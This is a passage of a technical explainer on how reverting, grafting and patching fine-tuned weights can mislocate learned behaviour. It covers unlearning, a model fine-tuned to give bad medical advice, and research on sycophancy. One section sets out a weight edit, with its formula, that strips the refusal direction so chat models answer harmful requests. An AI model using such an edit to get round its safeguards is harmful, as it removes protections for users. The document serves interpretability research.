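- Reverting either set leaves a margin of 3, so the answer is still right.
- Grafting either set onto the pretrained model also gives 3, so the answer becomes right.
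- Reverting both sets gives −2, and the answer is wrong.

In accuracy, each set seems unnecessary when we revert it and fully sufficient when we graft it. If the pretrained margin is m and the two sets add a and b, the tuned margin is m + a + b. Reverting the first set leaves m + b, so the margin drops by exactly a, however large b is. Grafting the first set also raises the margin by exactly a, so the interaction in margin is zero. When duplicates add directly to the logits, reverting one can therefore lower the margin without changing accuracy.

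CLIP doesn't add contributions exactly this way, because it rescales each image's vector to a fixed length before comparing it with the captions. But the nearly additive margins on Charts look much like this case.

Duplicates can also feed into the same unit before the output. Suppose both sets write the same feature into the residual stream, and a later unit adds a fixed 10 to the margin whenever it detects that feature. Reverting one set leaves the margin at 8, because the other set still supplies the feature. The later unit hasn't compensated for the reverted set, since its output is the same as before. Here too, the margin doesn't show that the reverted set contributed to the feature.

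A duplicate may also keep later components from responding. In three of the four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, two neurons carried most of the true-or-false signal. Weakening both neurons affected later components more than weakening either one alone. For small changes, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when they weaken only one.

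For CLIP, Liao and colleagues counted how often the VO-only and MLP-only models fixed the same mistakes. The pretrained model got 674 charts wrong, and both partial models corrected the same 532 of these, or 79%. On Aircraft, the share was 25%. They call this overlap "operational redundancy" and limit the claim to the models' outputs. Attention and MLP layers were trained together and act one after the other, so they may make the same corrections through different internal computations.

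We should also expect most of the large overlap on Charts, because both models do well there. If they had corrected charts independently, they would still have overlapped on about 77% of the mistakes. On Aircraft, the overlap was 11 points higher than independence predicts, but some of that difference may exist only because certain aircraft are easier to recognize than others.

### Compensation by later layers

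Take the image with a tuned margin of 8 again, and a set of changes that adds 5 directly. If later components add 4 more than before once we revert the set, the margin falls only to 7:

| Case | Margin after reversion | Change in later components' output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates that add directly | 3 | 0 | Still right |
| Duplicates that share a later unit | 8 | 0 | Still right |
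| Compensation | 7 | +4 | Still right |

All three reversions leave accuracy unchanged. We can use the margin to tell the first case from the other two, but we have to look at the later components to tell those two apart.

Compensation is possible in CLIP because each layer has an MLP after its attention heads, and the MLPs kept their tuned weights in this test. Liao and colleagues didn't measure compensation, so the 1.52 drop in the margin on Charts includes whatever effect it had. The VO changes might have contributed 1.52 with no compensation, or 5 with later layers restoring about 3.5.

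But compensation can't explain the contrast between reverting and grafting if a later component cancels the same fixed share of what the VO changes write in both the pretrained and tuned models, because it would then weaken the graft as much as the reversion. To produce the contrast, the later components must respond differently in the two models. Fine-tuning may have changed them, or their response may not be proportional, as with a backup that switches on only when the signal is nearly gone.

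Even if later components cancel a fixed share of what a set of changes writes, that share can be almost all of it. Reverting or grafting the changes then has little effect, so they appear to do nothing, like the head in a network with complete erasure.

For Charts, the saturated score and the overlap between the VO and MLP changes explain most of the null result. Compensation is consistent with the figures but isn't needed to explain them.

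Older reversion tests leave the same ambiguity. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) introduced a test that resets one layer of a trained network to its values from before training and leaves the others unchanged. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) used a version of this test to investigate where image models store memorized examples. Rewinding single layers to their weights from before the 30th round of training didn't reduce accuracy on these examples. The paper cites this, along with differences between architectures, as evidence that memorization is spread over many layers.

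That may well be right, since spreading the same information over several layers would produce duplicates. But accuracy on memorized examples is typically close to perfect at the end of training, so the score may be saturated. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) relies more on large drops in performance. It reverted single layers of fine-tuned image models and took a large drop as evidence that fine-tuning had made a critical change in that layer. A saturated score can't cause a large drop, though some of the drop can come from disrupting later layers.

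### From ablated activations to reverted weights

No published study seems to revert part of a weight update and then measure how much later components compensate. Reversion studies usually measure only the model's final output. For example, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) restored the original parameters of chosen components in models trained to forget certain knowledge, and scored how much of that knowledge came back. The idea that self-repair distorts reversion tests is an inference from experiments that ablate or alter activations.

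This inference is safe in one respect. A later layer receives only the residual stream, so it responds to a given change in the stream in the same way whatever caused the change. Reverting one component therefore has exactly the same effect on the rest of the model as keeping its current weights and replacing its output with what the old weights would have produced from the same input. This makes reversion a kind of activation patching, though nobody seems to have used this replacement value to measure self-repair.

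The size of the response is much less certain. The later components that Ahmad and colleagues measured responded roughly in proportion to the dose, as long as the core stayed within its normal range. If that holds more widely, a reversion that removes four fifths of a component's output should trigger about four fifths of the compensation that a full ablation would. But all their doses weakened or reversed a single signal, which separates true statements from false ones. Fine-tuning may have changed a component's output in quite different directions, including some that no later component compensates for.

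Fine-tuning may also change how strongly a model compensates. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on the two-name task and tracked self-repair for the same layer-9 name mover head. Self-repair grew steadily with training until it shifted abruptly. The study suggests that training produced more backup heads, but it covers only one head and describes itself as an initial investigation.

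Reverting weights in several layers at once also alters the components that might have compensated. Liao and colleagues reverted the VO changes in all six tuned layers of CLIP at once. The heads in the later layers could still respond to what was missing, but only with their old value and output weights. Reverting one layer at a time would leave the later heads fully tuned, so the six separate losses needn't add up to the loss from reverting all six at once.

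## How reverting and patching can point to the wrong place

A component can contribute even if reverting it changes nothing. A large effect can also mislead, because the component that produces it may not be where fine-tuning made the relevant change.

### Unchanged weights with changed inputs

A component's output depends on its weights and on what it reads from the residual stream. Fine-tuning can therefore change what an attention head does without touching the head. Let h₀ and h₁ be the head before and after fine-tuning, and x₀ and x₁ the streams it receives in the original and tuned models. The change in its output is the sum of two parts:

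change due to its own weights = h₁(x₁) − h₀(x₁)

change due to its inputs = h₀(x₁) − h₀(x₀)

Reverting the head's weights undoes only the effect of the change in those weights. Activation patching, which pastes in h₀(x₀) from the original model, also undoes the effect of the change in the head's input. Suppose the head added 2 logits to a safe answer before fine-tuning and subtracts 1 now, and that its old weights would subtract 0.8 given the tuned model's stream. Patching the head then changes its contribution by 3 logits, but only 0.2 of that is due to the change in its own weights.

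A researcher posted an exploratory experiment online in August 2026 that illustrates the problem. It used a version of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that gives bad medical advice as a result of fine-tuning with LoRA. This method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trained correction, the adapter, to some of the weight matrices.

The researcher divided the model into 1,008 units (784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP layers). The aim was to find a small set of units whose outputs, copied from the original model on the same prompt, would make the answers safe. The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices. Another language model then rated the answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which version had written them:

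| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned model, 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The patch replaced the outputs of these 17 heads, not their weights, so its effect doesn't show that fine-tuning put the bad advice there. How much the adapter had changed a unit also didn't predict how much patching that unit helped. The rank correlation was −0.167, where 0 would mean no relation.

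The researcher describes the adapter as a correction to the matrices that MLP layers use to write to the residual stream. If that is right, all 17 heads still have their original weights, so reverting those weights would do nothing, and the whole effect of the patch comes from the heads' inputs.

However, this description is hard to reconcile with the search, which ranked all the units by how much the adapter had changed them and tested only the top 200. If the adapter had changed only MLP slices, and had done so in every layer, those 200 would all have been MLP slices and no head could have reached the final set. So the adapter may also have changed attention weights, or it may have changed so few layers that unchanged heads filled the remaining places in the top 200. Inspecting the adapter's matrices would show which.

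The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems. If it covers only the 200 units the search tested, it leaves out the units that changed least, and this restricted range can hide a real relation.

The controls give partial support. On multiple-choice questions, patching the chosen heads moved the score 8.0 logits towards the safe answers, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But patching the chosen heads also raised the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with medical advice. Accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%. The other model did not rate written answers from the version with random units patched, so the 27 safe answers out of 36 have no matching control.

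The experiment also used only one training seed. A similar search on Llama-3.1-8B found 14 units that raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama model. That search found almost nothing until the researcher loosened one of its settings.

The results are fair evidence that restoring these heads' outputs is enough to remove most of the bad advice in this one model, but they don't establish which changed weights caused that advice.

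Sun and colleagues compared activation patching with copying weights, using their task of following an instruction to answer in capital letters. Activation patching mostly picked out heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while copying weights picked out neurons in earlier layers. The two rankings had little overlap, but Sun and colleagues see the results as compatible. If the heads only pass on a signal that the earlier neurons supply, activation patching finds where the signal passes through, and copying weights finds candidates for where it starts.

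Experiments that freeze weights during training give separate evidence that weights can keep their values and still lose their function. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, retrained an image classifier, VGG-8, to recognize digits while holding 70% of its units fixed. When Aguilar cut the connections from the trainable units into the frozen ones, a frozen core of units chosen for the size of their contributions kept 57% accuracy on the old images. When the connections stayed open, the same choice of units kept less of the old accuracy than a random choice did. The core's frozen weights were the same in both versions, so freezing them was not enough to preserve what they did.

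Such connections are harder to cut in a transformer because its components all read the same residual stream. Aguilar taught the language model Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts and tracked its lowest score on three older multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing gives about 0.25. The score fell from 0.577 to 0.263 when all the weights could change, and still fell to 0.356 when all the attention weights were frozen. We can't infer from these scores how badly the frozen heads worked, because some of the loss probably comes from changes in the MLP weights themselves. Aguilar also chose a high learning rate to stress the old abilities.

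### Receiving models that already know the answer

If we patch part of one model into another and the function appears, the patched part may have supplied it, or the receiving model may already have had most of it. Similarly, a geography teacher handed a note that says only "capital of Australia?" will answer correctly from memory.

The same is true of grafted weights. Sun and colleagues copied weights into a pretrained model so that it would follow the instruction to use capitals. The model could presumably already write in capitals, so the copied weights may have supplied only the tendency to do so when asked.

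This matters most in research on unlearning, fine-tuning meant to make a model forget something. It is hard to tell whether the fine-tuning removed the knowledge or only stopped the model from expressing it.

In 2024, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* approached this by restoring parts of the original model. The researchers trained LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to forget ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter. They treated an MLP layer's output as a sum of value vectors, which are fixed weights, each multiplied by a coefficient that the layer computes from its input. They then restored the value vectors, the coefficients or the attention outputs, five layers at a time, and measured how far the logits returned to those of the original model:

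recovery = 1 − (error after restoring / error before restoring)

Restoring the value vectors gave a recovery below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring attention outputs in later layers raised recovery above 0.3 in one model and 0.4 in the other. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention outputs together raised it above 0.9. The study concludes that unlearning left the stored knowledge in place and worked mainly by changing the coefficients in the last layers.

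Restoring value vectors reverts weights, whereas restoring coefficients or attention outputs copies in activations from a run of the original model. By its last layers, the original model has already recalled the fact, so copying its coefficients also brings in the effects of all the earlier layers. High recovery therefore doesn't establish that unlearning changed the weights of the last layers. The study itself found that restoring attention outputs partly restores the later coefficients.

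The near-zero recovery from restoring value vectors doesn't establish that they were intact, because a value vector with a tiny coefficient contributes almost nothing whether or not it is damaged. Suppose unlearning cuts a coefficient from 1 to 0.1 and also halves the value vector's effect per unit of coefficient, from 4 logits to 2. The contribution falls from 4 logits to 0.2. Restoring only the value vector raises it to 0.4, while restoring only the coefficient raises it to 2.

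The original coefficients worked very well with the unlearned model's own value vectors, which is the better evidence that those vectors survived. This test is meant to show what the receiving model can still supply, so that model's contribution is a finding rather than a flaw in the test.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, patch in the other direction, from the unlearned model into one that still knows the facts. Their score uses three models:

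- The full model learned all the facts.
- The retain model learned everything except the facts to forget.
- The unlearned model started as the full model and then went through unlearning.

They copy the residual stream from the unlearned model into the full model, one layer at a time, at the positions where the model predicts the answer. If the copied stream still contains what the full model needs, the answer's log-probability hardly falls. They then compare this with the fall when the stream comes from the retain model, which never had the facts:

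erasure at a layer = fall with the unlearned model's stream / fall with the retain model's stream

They limit each ratio to between 0 and 1 and leave out layers where the retain model's stream lowers the log-probability by 0.05 or less. The final score is an average of the remaining ratios, with more weight on layers where the retain model's stream lowers the log-probability more. A score of 1 means the knowledge is as absent as if the model had never learned it, and 0 means it is intact.

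In one example, the answer was "historical fiction" and the unlearning method had trained the model to prefer "I don't know". At layer 13, the retain model's stream lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's by 0.299, which gives an erasure of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the knowledge seemed to still be there. The logit lens, which converts each layer's stream directly into token predictions, gave 0.801 on the same example. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to unlearning having moved the knowledge into a form that direct decoding misses but the full model's later layers can still use.

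Another possible explanation is that the full model, which has the fact in its weights, supplied some of the answer itself. The patch also covers only the positions where the model predicts the answer, so later attention heads can still read the full model's own processing of the question. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *TULIP* to two older patching methods, though not to Lee and colleagues' score. They argue that if the receiving model already has the fact in its weights, its later layers may supply it, so a successful patch doesn't show that the patched activations contained the fact.

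Comparing against the retain model gives some protection. The retain model's stream can't contain the fact, so if the full model still answers correctly after receiving that stream, it must have produced the answer by other means. In the "historical fiction" example, this happened in the first six layers, and the score excluded them.

But the full model can also fill in part of an answer in the layers that count toward the score. In the same example, the retain model's stream lowered the log-probability by only 0.346 at layer 9, compared with 1.713 at layer 15. The ratio corrects for this only if the full model can add as much to the retain model's stream as to the unlearned model's. If the unlearned model's stream contains better clues to the answer than the retain model's, the score will be too low and the knowledge will look more intact than it is.

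In a direct check, Lee and colleagues used the score to separate 30 models that had trained on the facts from 30 that hadn't. Its accuracy was 0.971, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If the full model usually completed the facts by itself, models that hadn't trained on them would score as if they had. However, the check used ordinary trained models, not unlearned ones, and all of them were small and trained on facts about invented authors.

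The score can also overstate erasure. If unlearning distorts the stream so much that the full model's later layers stop working properly, the answer's log-probability falls and the damage counts as erasure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't distinguish such damage from perfect unlearning, and they recommend also checking the model's general abilities.

Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a receiving model that never learned the facts. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on a full set of facts about invented authors and another on the same set minus the facts to forget. On those missing facts, the second copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly on its own, probably because many of them are easy to guess. It predicted 100% correctly when they copied in a single vector from the first copy's residual stream, at the position used to predict the next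 token. Since the second copy had never seen the facts, the vector must have supplied whatever it was missing.

The 100% is less impressive if the copying is done near the last layer, where the vector already nearly determines the output. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for the earliest layer at which copying works and keeps working at every later layer. This layer varied widely between tokens, so the model does not form all these answers at a single layer. The test also shows only that the answer is in the stream by a certain layer, not which weights put it there.

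The 17-head experiment has the same ambiguity. LoRA leaves the original weights in place, so the fine-tuned model may still have its accurate medical knowledge, and patching the heads may work only by stopping the adapter from overriding it. The researcher suggests something similar.

A smaller test by the same researcher is consistent with this. It used the average difference between the two models' activations as a single direction. Removing that direction from the fine-tuned model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15. Adding it to the original model lowered the number from 14 to 9, but adding a random direction of the same size lowered it to 12. With only 15 questions, this is weak evidence that the direction can produce bad advice in a model that doesn't already give it.

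### Reversions that break other layers

Reverting a component can also make it look more important than it is. For example, fine-tuning can change how one layer passes information to another, so that the old version of one no longer works with the new version of the other.

Suppose an early layer writes a number a, a later layer multiplies it by b, and the output is a × b. Before fine-tuning, a and b are both 1, so the output is 1. Afterwards a is −2 and b is −1, so the output is 2, an improvement of 1:

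| Model | a | b | Output | Loss compared with tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | −2 | −1 | 2 | |
| Early layer reverted | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Later layer reverted | −2 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Both reverted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reverting either layer reduces performance by at least three times the whole improvement. Most of that drop comes from the mismatch between old and new weights. When we revert the early layer, part of the drop comes from the later layer, which receives the opposite sign from the one it was trained on. When we revert the later layer, its old weights handle their input incorrectly because they were never trained on it.

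Reverting a component that triggers a behaviour can also overstate that component's role. Suppose fine-tuning trains an early layer to detect a code word and ten later layers to write in French whenever the early layer has detected it. Reverting the early layer removes the whole behaviour, even though nearly everything the model learned about writing French in this situation is in the later layers. Reverting those ten layers instead also removes the whole behaviour. Each result shows that the behaviour depends on the reverted change, but the two losses add up to 200%, so we can't treat them as shares of the behaviour.

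No published layer-wise reversion experiment seems to isolate the effect of mismatch. The closest experiments rewind part of a network to an earlier point in its training. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) did this with ResNet18, an image classifier, rewinding one convolutional module at a time and leaving the others at their final values. Rewinding most modules had little effect on performance, but rewinding one in the network's second stage had a larger effect. The results were similar for training loss, training error and test error.

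When rewinding one module alone causes a large drop in performance, that module may have learned something the network can't do without, or the modules around it may have adapted to its final weights. The drop doesn't show which. The medical-imaging study treats large drops after reverting a layer as evidence of a critical change, but they could have either cause.

It might seem safer to rewind a component gradually. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) does this with mixtures of a component's initial and final weights:

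mixed weights = (1 − α) × initial weights + α × final weights

The criticality score is the smallest α that keeps the drop in performance within a chosen limit. A low score means that the component can move most of the way back to the start of the path without much harm. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) uses a related measure and points out that the theory behind it doesn't depend on where the path starts. The path could therefore start from the pretrained weights, which would make the test a gradual reversion.

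But mismatch still affects the score. In the example above, moving only the later layer along this path gives b = 1 − 2α and an output of 4α − 2. If we allow the output to drop by 0.5, to 1.5, α must be at least 0.875. A layer that added the whole improvement of 1 by itself, with no mismatch, would have an output of 1 + α and a score of only 0.5. The mismatched layer therefore looks much more critical than a layer that produces the whole improvement.

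Aguilar's freezing experiments suggest that mismatch can be serious in real networks. A frozen unit, like a reverted component, has its old weights but receives inputs from units that have changed. In Aguilar's experiments, the other units could adapt to the frozen ones during training. Reversion happens after training, so the other units have no chance to adapt and the mismatch could well be worse.

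In the CLIP experiments, however, reverting did not, on net, overstate the changes' effect on accuracy. Liao and colleagues reverted and grafted three groups of changes (value and output weights, query and key weights, and MLP weights) in each of five settings. The loss from reverting was smaller than the gain from grafting in all fifteen cases, whereas mismatch should make it larger, by the identity between reverting and grafting. On the aircraft images, for example, reverting the MLP changes lowered accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, while grafting them raised it by 29.5.

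This doesn't rule out breakage in those models, because overlap between the groups and large margins would both reduce the losses and could outweigh the effect of breakage. Reverting a single layer instead of all six tuned layers might also cause more mismatch, because it would leave old and new weights of the same kind next to each other.

A large drop can also mean only that a layer is easy to disrupt. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested this in fine-tuned models by zeroing the directions that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, had used to read the answer, and comparing the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random directions in the same layer. On one task, parity (deciding whether a count is odd or even), zeroing the probe's directions did less damage than zeroing random ones in 22 of 24 layers of Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, and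 in 10 of 12 layers of a Pythia model. Zeroing the probe's directions did clearly more damage only in the last two or three layers.

These experiments ablate activations, but if almost any disturbance to an early layer harms the model, reverting that layer's weights would probably harm it too. A large drop in performance after reverting such a layer shows that the tuned model works badly with the old weights there. We would need to know that an unrelated change of similar size does less harm before attributing the drop to what the layer learned in fine-tuning.

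Checking that the model's other abilities survive also helps, though a single check can miss the damage. The researcher who ran the 17-head experiment also searched for the units behind sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, this time by switching units off instead of patching them. The three units with the largest effects were heads in the first layer. Switching them off left performance on science questions intact, but a separate measure of agreeableness fell from 99% to 51%, 57% or 82%, depending on the head.

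## Compensation that comes from further training

In all the tests described so far, the weights stay fixed once someone has ablated, reverted or patched part of the model. Some researchers then train the damaged model further and check whether the function returns. It often does, but recovery through training is a different process from self-repair and gives much weaker evidence about where the function was.

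### Repair in one run and recovery through training

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, using the weights the model already had. Retraining changes those weights and also supplies examples with the correct answers, which the damaged model may no longer contain.

Suppose a model outputs a × x + b × x, the correct output is x, and fine-tuning has set a to 1 and b to 0. If we set a to 0 and hold it there, the output is 0, and nothing in the model compensates for the loss. If we then train b on the original examples, it moves to 1 and the model is right again. So b learns the function during the further training, even though it had no part in it before.

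The two processes also differ when we undo the removal. After self-repair, putting the component back gives exactly the original model, because nothing else has changed. Further training changes other weights, so in the example, setting a back to 1 after training b gives 2x, twice the correct output.

The score right after a removal already includes any self-repair. Whatever the model gains after that comes from the new training.

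### Relearning a pruned concept

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three older language models to find the names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they respond to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of flagged names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

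| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT regained nearly all of its lost performance in two epochs of further training. The original fine-tuning took only three epochs, so this quick recovery doesn't show that the pruned model still had traces of the skill.

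In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the place-name neurons, and the model still recovered fully. The randomly pruned model started from a lower score and gained more in the first two epochs (0.111 against 0.069), although Lo and colleagues describe its recovery as slower. Recovery is therefore weak evidence about what the removed neurons were doing.

After retraining, the concept was also in different places. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons that respond most to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. One layer 5 neuron that had responded to words like "Bronze" and "Egyptian" began to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well. Pruning probably caused some of the shift between layers directly, because it removed the most responsive neurons, many of them in the last layers. Still, looking only at the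 retrained model would give the wrong idea of where the concept had been.

Retraining doesn't always restore accuracy. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed neurons from image classifiers according to the size of their weights. In two ResNet models that sort images into ten classes, removing the top 10% cut accuracy to about 10%, which is chance, and 20 epochs of retraining didn't raise it. Retraining restored accuracy when any other band of neurons was removed.

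A new ResNet can learn this task from scratch, so a damaged one that stays at chance after further training has probably lost something it needs to learn at all, such as a working path from input to output. Its failure to recover therefore doesn't show that the top neurons held the information needed for the task.

Retraining only part of a model is a narrower test. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) disabled one pathway in a recurrent network, a type that processes its input step by step, and then retrained only the output layer. This recovered part of the lost performance on one task and almost none on another, parity. So a mismatch between the old output layer and the rest of the network was not the only cause of the drop. A full recovery would have shown that the rest of the network still computed enough to give the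 answer, though the old output layer might never have used that information.

### The same region grafted and retrained

Panigrahi and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the small regions they had found in RoBERTa. Besides grafting a region's fine-tuned values, they went back to the pretrained model and trained only that region. Here are the results on QNLI, where guessing scores about 50%:

| Model | Accuracy |
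|---|---|
| All weights fine-tuned | 88.0% |
| Region grafted | 84.7% |
| Same region retrained alone | 87.4% |
| Random region of the same size, grafted | 50.7% |

The whole weight update achieves 88.0%, but this doesn't show where in the weights the improvement is located. Grafting a small part of the update onto the pretrained weights achieves 84.7%, so that part is enough for most of the improvement. This is evidence about location because the grafted values are the ones that ordinary fine-tuning produced. An arbitrary part of the same size is not enough, since it achieves only 50.7%.

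The 87.4% comes from a different model, in which these weights have new values. It shows that they can learn the task when no other weights are allowed to change. In ordinary fine-tuning, these weights changed together with all the others. When they trained alone, they could settle on values that suit a network in which everything else is pretrained. The extra 2.7 points are therefore not evidence that the graft missed part of the skill already in the region.

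The retrained region also behaves differently from the graft on unfamiliar data. Panigrahi and colleagues tested the QNLI models on SNLI, which has pairs of statements instead of questions and answers. The graft scored 80.1%, the retrained region 66.4% and the fully fine-tuned model 62.1%. Results for the retrained region varied a lot between training samples, but the order was the same on MNLI, a similar dataset (71.8%, 67.0% and 65.7%). The same few thousand weights can evidently hold two different solutions that perform similarly on the original task.

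BitFit, a method that trains only a model's biases, is an even clearer case. It scored 87.8% on QNLI, almost as much as full fine-tuning. But when Panigrahi and colleagues grafted the biases from a fully fine-tuned model onto the pretrained model, the result was poor. The biases could learn the task when trained alone, even though ordinary fine-tuning hadn't stored it in them. The group avoided retraining when locating skills because it can change the mechanism they wanted to find.

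### Random weights that learn as well

The 87.4% would be better evidence for that particular region if other regions of the same size couldn't match it, but work on other models suggests that many could.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained only a random selection of weights in the query and value matrices of OPT language models. Training 0.01% of the weights gave an average score of 60.6 over eleven tasks in the smallest model, compared with 62.4 for full fine-tuning. In the two larger models, this method did slightly better than full fine-tuning. It needed much higher learning rates, which may be why earlier researchers thought it worked poorly.

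Both groups used the sentiment task SST-2. Training a random 0.01% of the weights in the smallest OPT model gave 86.1% accuracy, close to the 88.1% from full fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, grafting a random 0.01% gave only 77.8%, compared with 92.3% from full fine-tuning, and a random graft ten times as large did no better. The models differ, so the gaps can't be compared precisely, but training a random sample of weights nearly matched full fine-tuning, whereas grafting a random sample of an existing update had almost no effect.

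*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* trained twenty random sets of weights, each 1% of the total, with reinforcement learning on maths and sorting tasks. Nearly all did at least as well as full training, though any two sets shared only about 1% of their weights. Success after retraining a set of weights therefore doesn't show that the function is located there.

The proposed explanation is that only a few directions of change matter for the task, and each is spread over nearly all the weights, so any large enough sample of weights can produce them. One model had an estimated 44 such directions, but performance collapsed once fewer than about 0.01% of the weights could change, or around 49,000 weights in that model. The number of directions therefore doesn't explain where the limit lies. The position of the weights also mattered somewhat, since training only the first or last layer did worse than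 training a random set.

Retraining would be more informative if it led back to the same weights, and Mukherjee and colleagues report that it nearly does. They identified the weights that reinforcement learning had changed, returned to the starting model, and trained only those weights on the same data. The new models scored at least as well as those from the first run. For two training methods, 94.0% and 90.5% of all the weights ended up with the same values as in the first run.

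Most of that agreement is automatic, because it includes the weights that neither run changed. With the second method, those were between 77% and 80% of the total, so only a little over half of the weights that did train ended up the same. All the weights matched when the tolerance was ten times as loose, but that tolerance may be larger than many of the changes.

### A behaviour that returns while the edit stays

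In these experiments, researchers removed something and retrained the model to see whether it could learn it again. Fine-tuning for other purposes can also bring back what was removed. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five chat models to stop them refusing harmful requests, then gave them routine further training.

They first compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction d in the residual stream that goes with refusing. They then changed the matrices that write to the stream:

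edited W = W − a × d(dᵀW)

The term dᵀW describes which inputs make a layer write along d, and how strongly. When a = 1, the layer can no longer write along d. Glass and colleagues used this full edit on three Llama models and an adjustable version, with a different strength in each layer, on the other two. Replacing the minus sign with a plus made answers shorter.

Every edited model then went through two kinds of training, in separate runs that could change all the weights. Supervised fine-tuning used general questions with model answers, of which about 0.1% were refusals. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) used scores from a reward model, which rates harmful answers low. This table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused:

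| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF | Original, then supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect and RLHF only 2%. The edit was probably still having some effect in SOLAR, despite the model's apparently complete recovery, because the same training would have taken the unedited model to 79% (last column). The averages aren't a fair comparison of the two methods, since RLHF used different data, fewer steps and a tenth of the learning rate. The edit for shorter answers survived RLHF in all five models and supervised fine-tuning in three, perhaps because little in the data rewarded longer answers.

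To see whether training had simply reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues measured how much of the layers' ability to write along d had come back:

recovery = (‖dᵀW‖ after training − ‖dᵀW‖ edited) / (‖dᵀW‖ original − ‖dᵀW‖ edited)

The mean over all 20 runs was 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02. The mean was 0.010 in the supervised runs on refusal, where most of the behaviour returned.

This ratio compares only lengths, so they also looked at the direction of the changes. Training had changed what the layers write along d about 2.9 times as much as what they write along a random direction. But in the six runs with the full edit, the new pattern had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the pattern the edit had removed. The layers had begun to write a little along d again, mostly in response to different inputs. Across the whole edited matrices, training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit.

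The behaviour clearly returned without the old weights being restored. It is less clear that training favoured a way around the edit, because the updates were too small to reverse it. In the supervised refusal runs, the change along d averaged about 2% of the original strength, so it could have undone only about 2% of a full edit even if all of it had gone towards reversing the edit.

A small change in weights can still have a large effect if it responds to the right inputs. Glass and colleagues didn't measure how active the refusal direction was on harmful requests after training, and they checked only the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers. New weights may have reactivated the old direction, or the models may now refuse by another route. The researchers suspect the latter and suggest steering the trained models again to see whether the refusals stop, but they didn't run that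 test.

The edited SOLAR model refused 4% of harmful requests before the extra training, which shows that the edited weights were involved in refusing. After the training it refused 62%, with the edit still almost fully in place. Someone who saw only the trained model might wrongly conclude that those weights had nothing to do with refusing.

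## Tests that tell compensation from absence

When reverting a set of changed weights has no effect, fine-tuning may have put nothing useful there, or something may be hiding their contribution. Retraining can't show which is true, because it produces a different model. In the tests below, which involve no training, researchers change what they measure, which later components are allowed to respond, or how many weights they revert at once.

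### Margins, grafts and matched random sets

The easiest step is to record the correct answer's margin over its strongest rival as well as accuracy, and to graft the same weights as well as reverting them. Liao and colleagues recommend doing both, using the same examples for every version of the model, and listing exactly which weights and biases change. On their financial charts, adding the margin and the grafts was enough to overturn the null result for the value and output (VO) weights.

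A null result should also come with an upper limit on the effect the test could have missed. Liao and colleagues resampled their 780 test charts 2,000 times and got a 95% interval of −0.8 to 0.8 percentage points for the accuracy lost by reverting VO. That makes a loss of two points unlikely, though only for this one trained model. Smaller tests rule out much less. If none of 50 answers goes from right to wrong, the true rate of such changes could still be about 6%.

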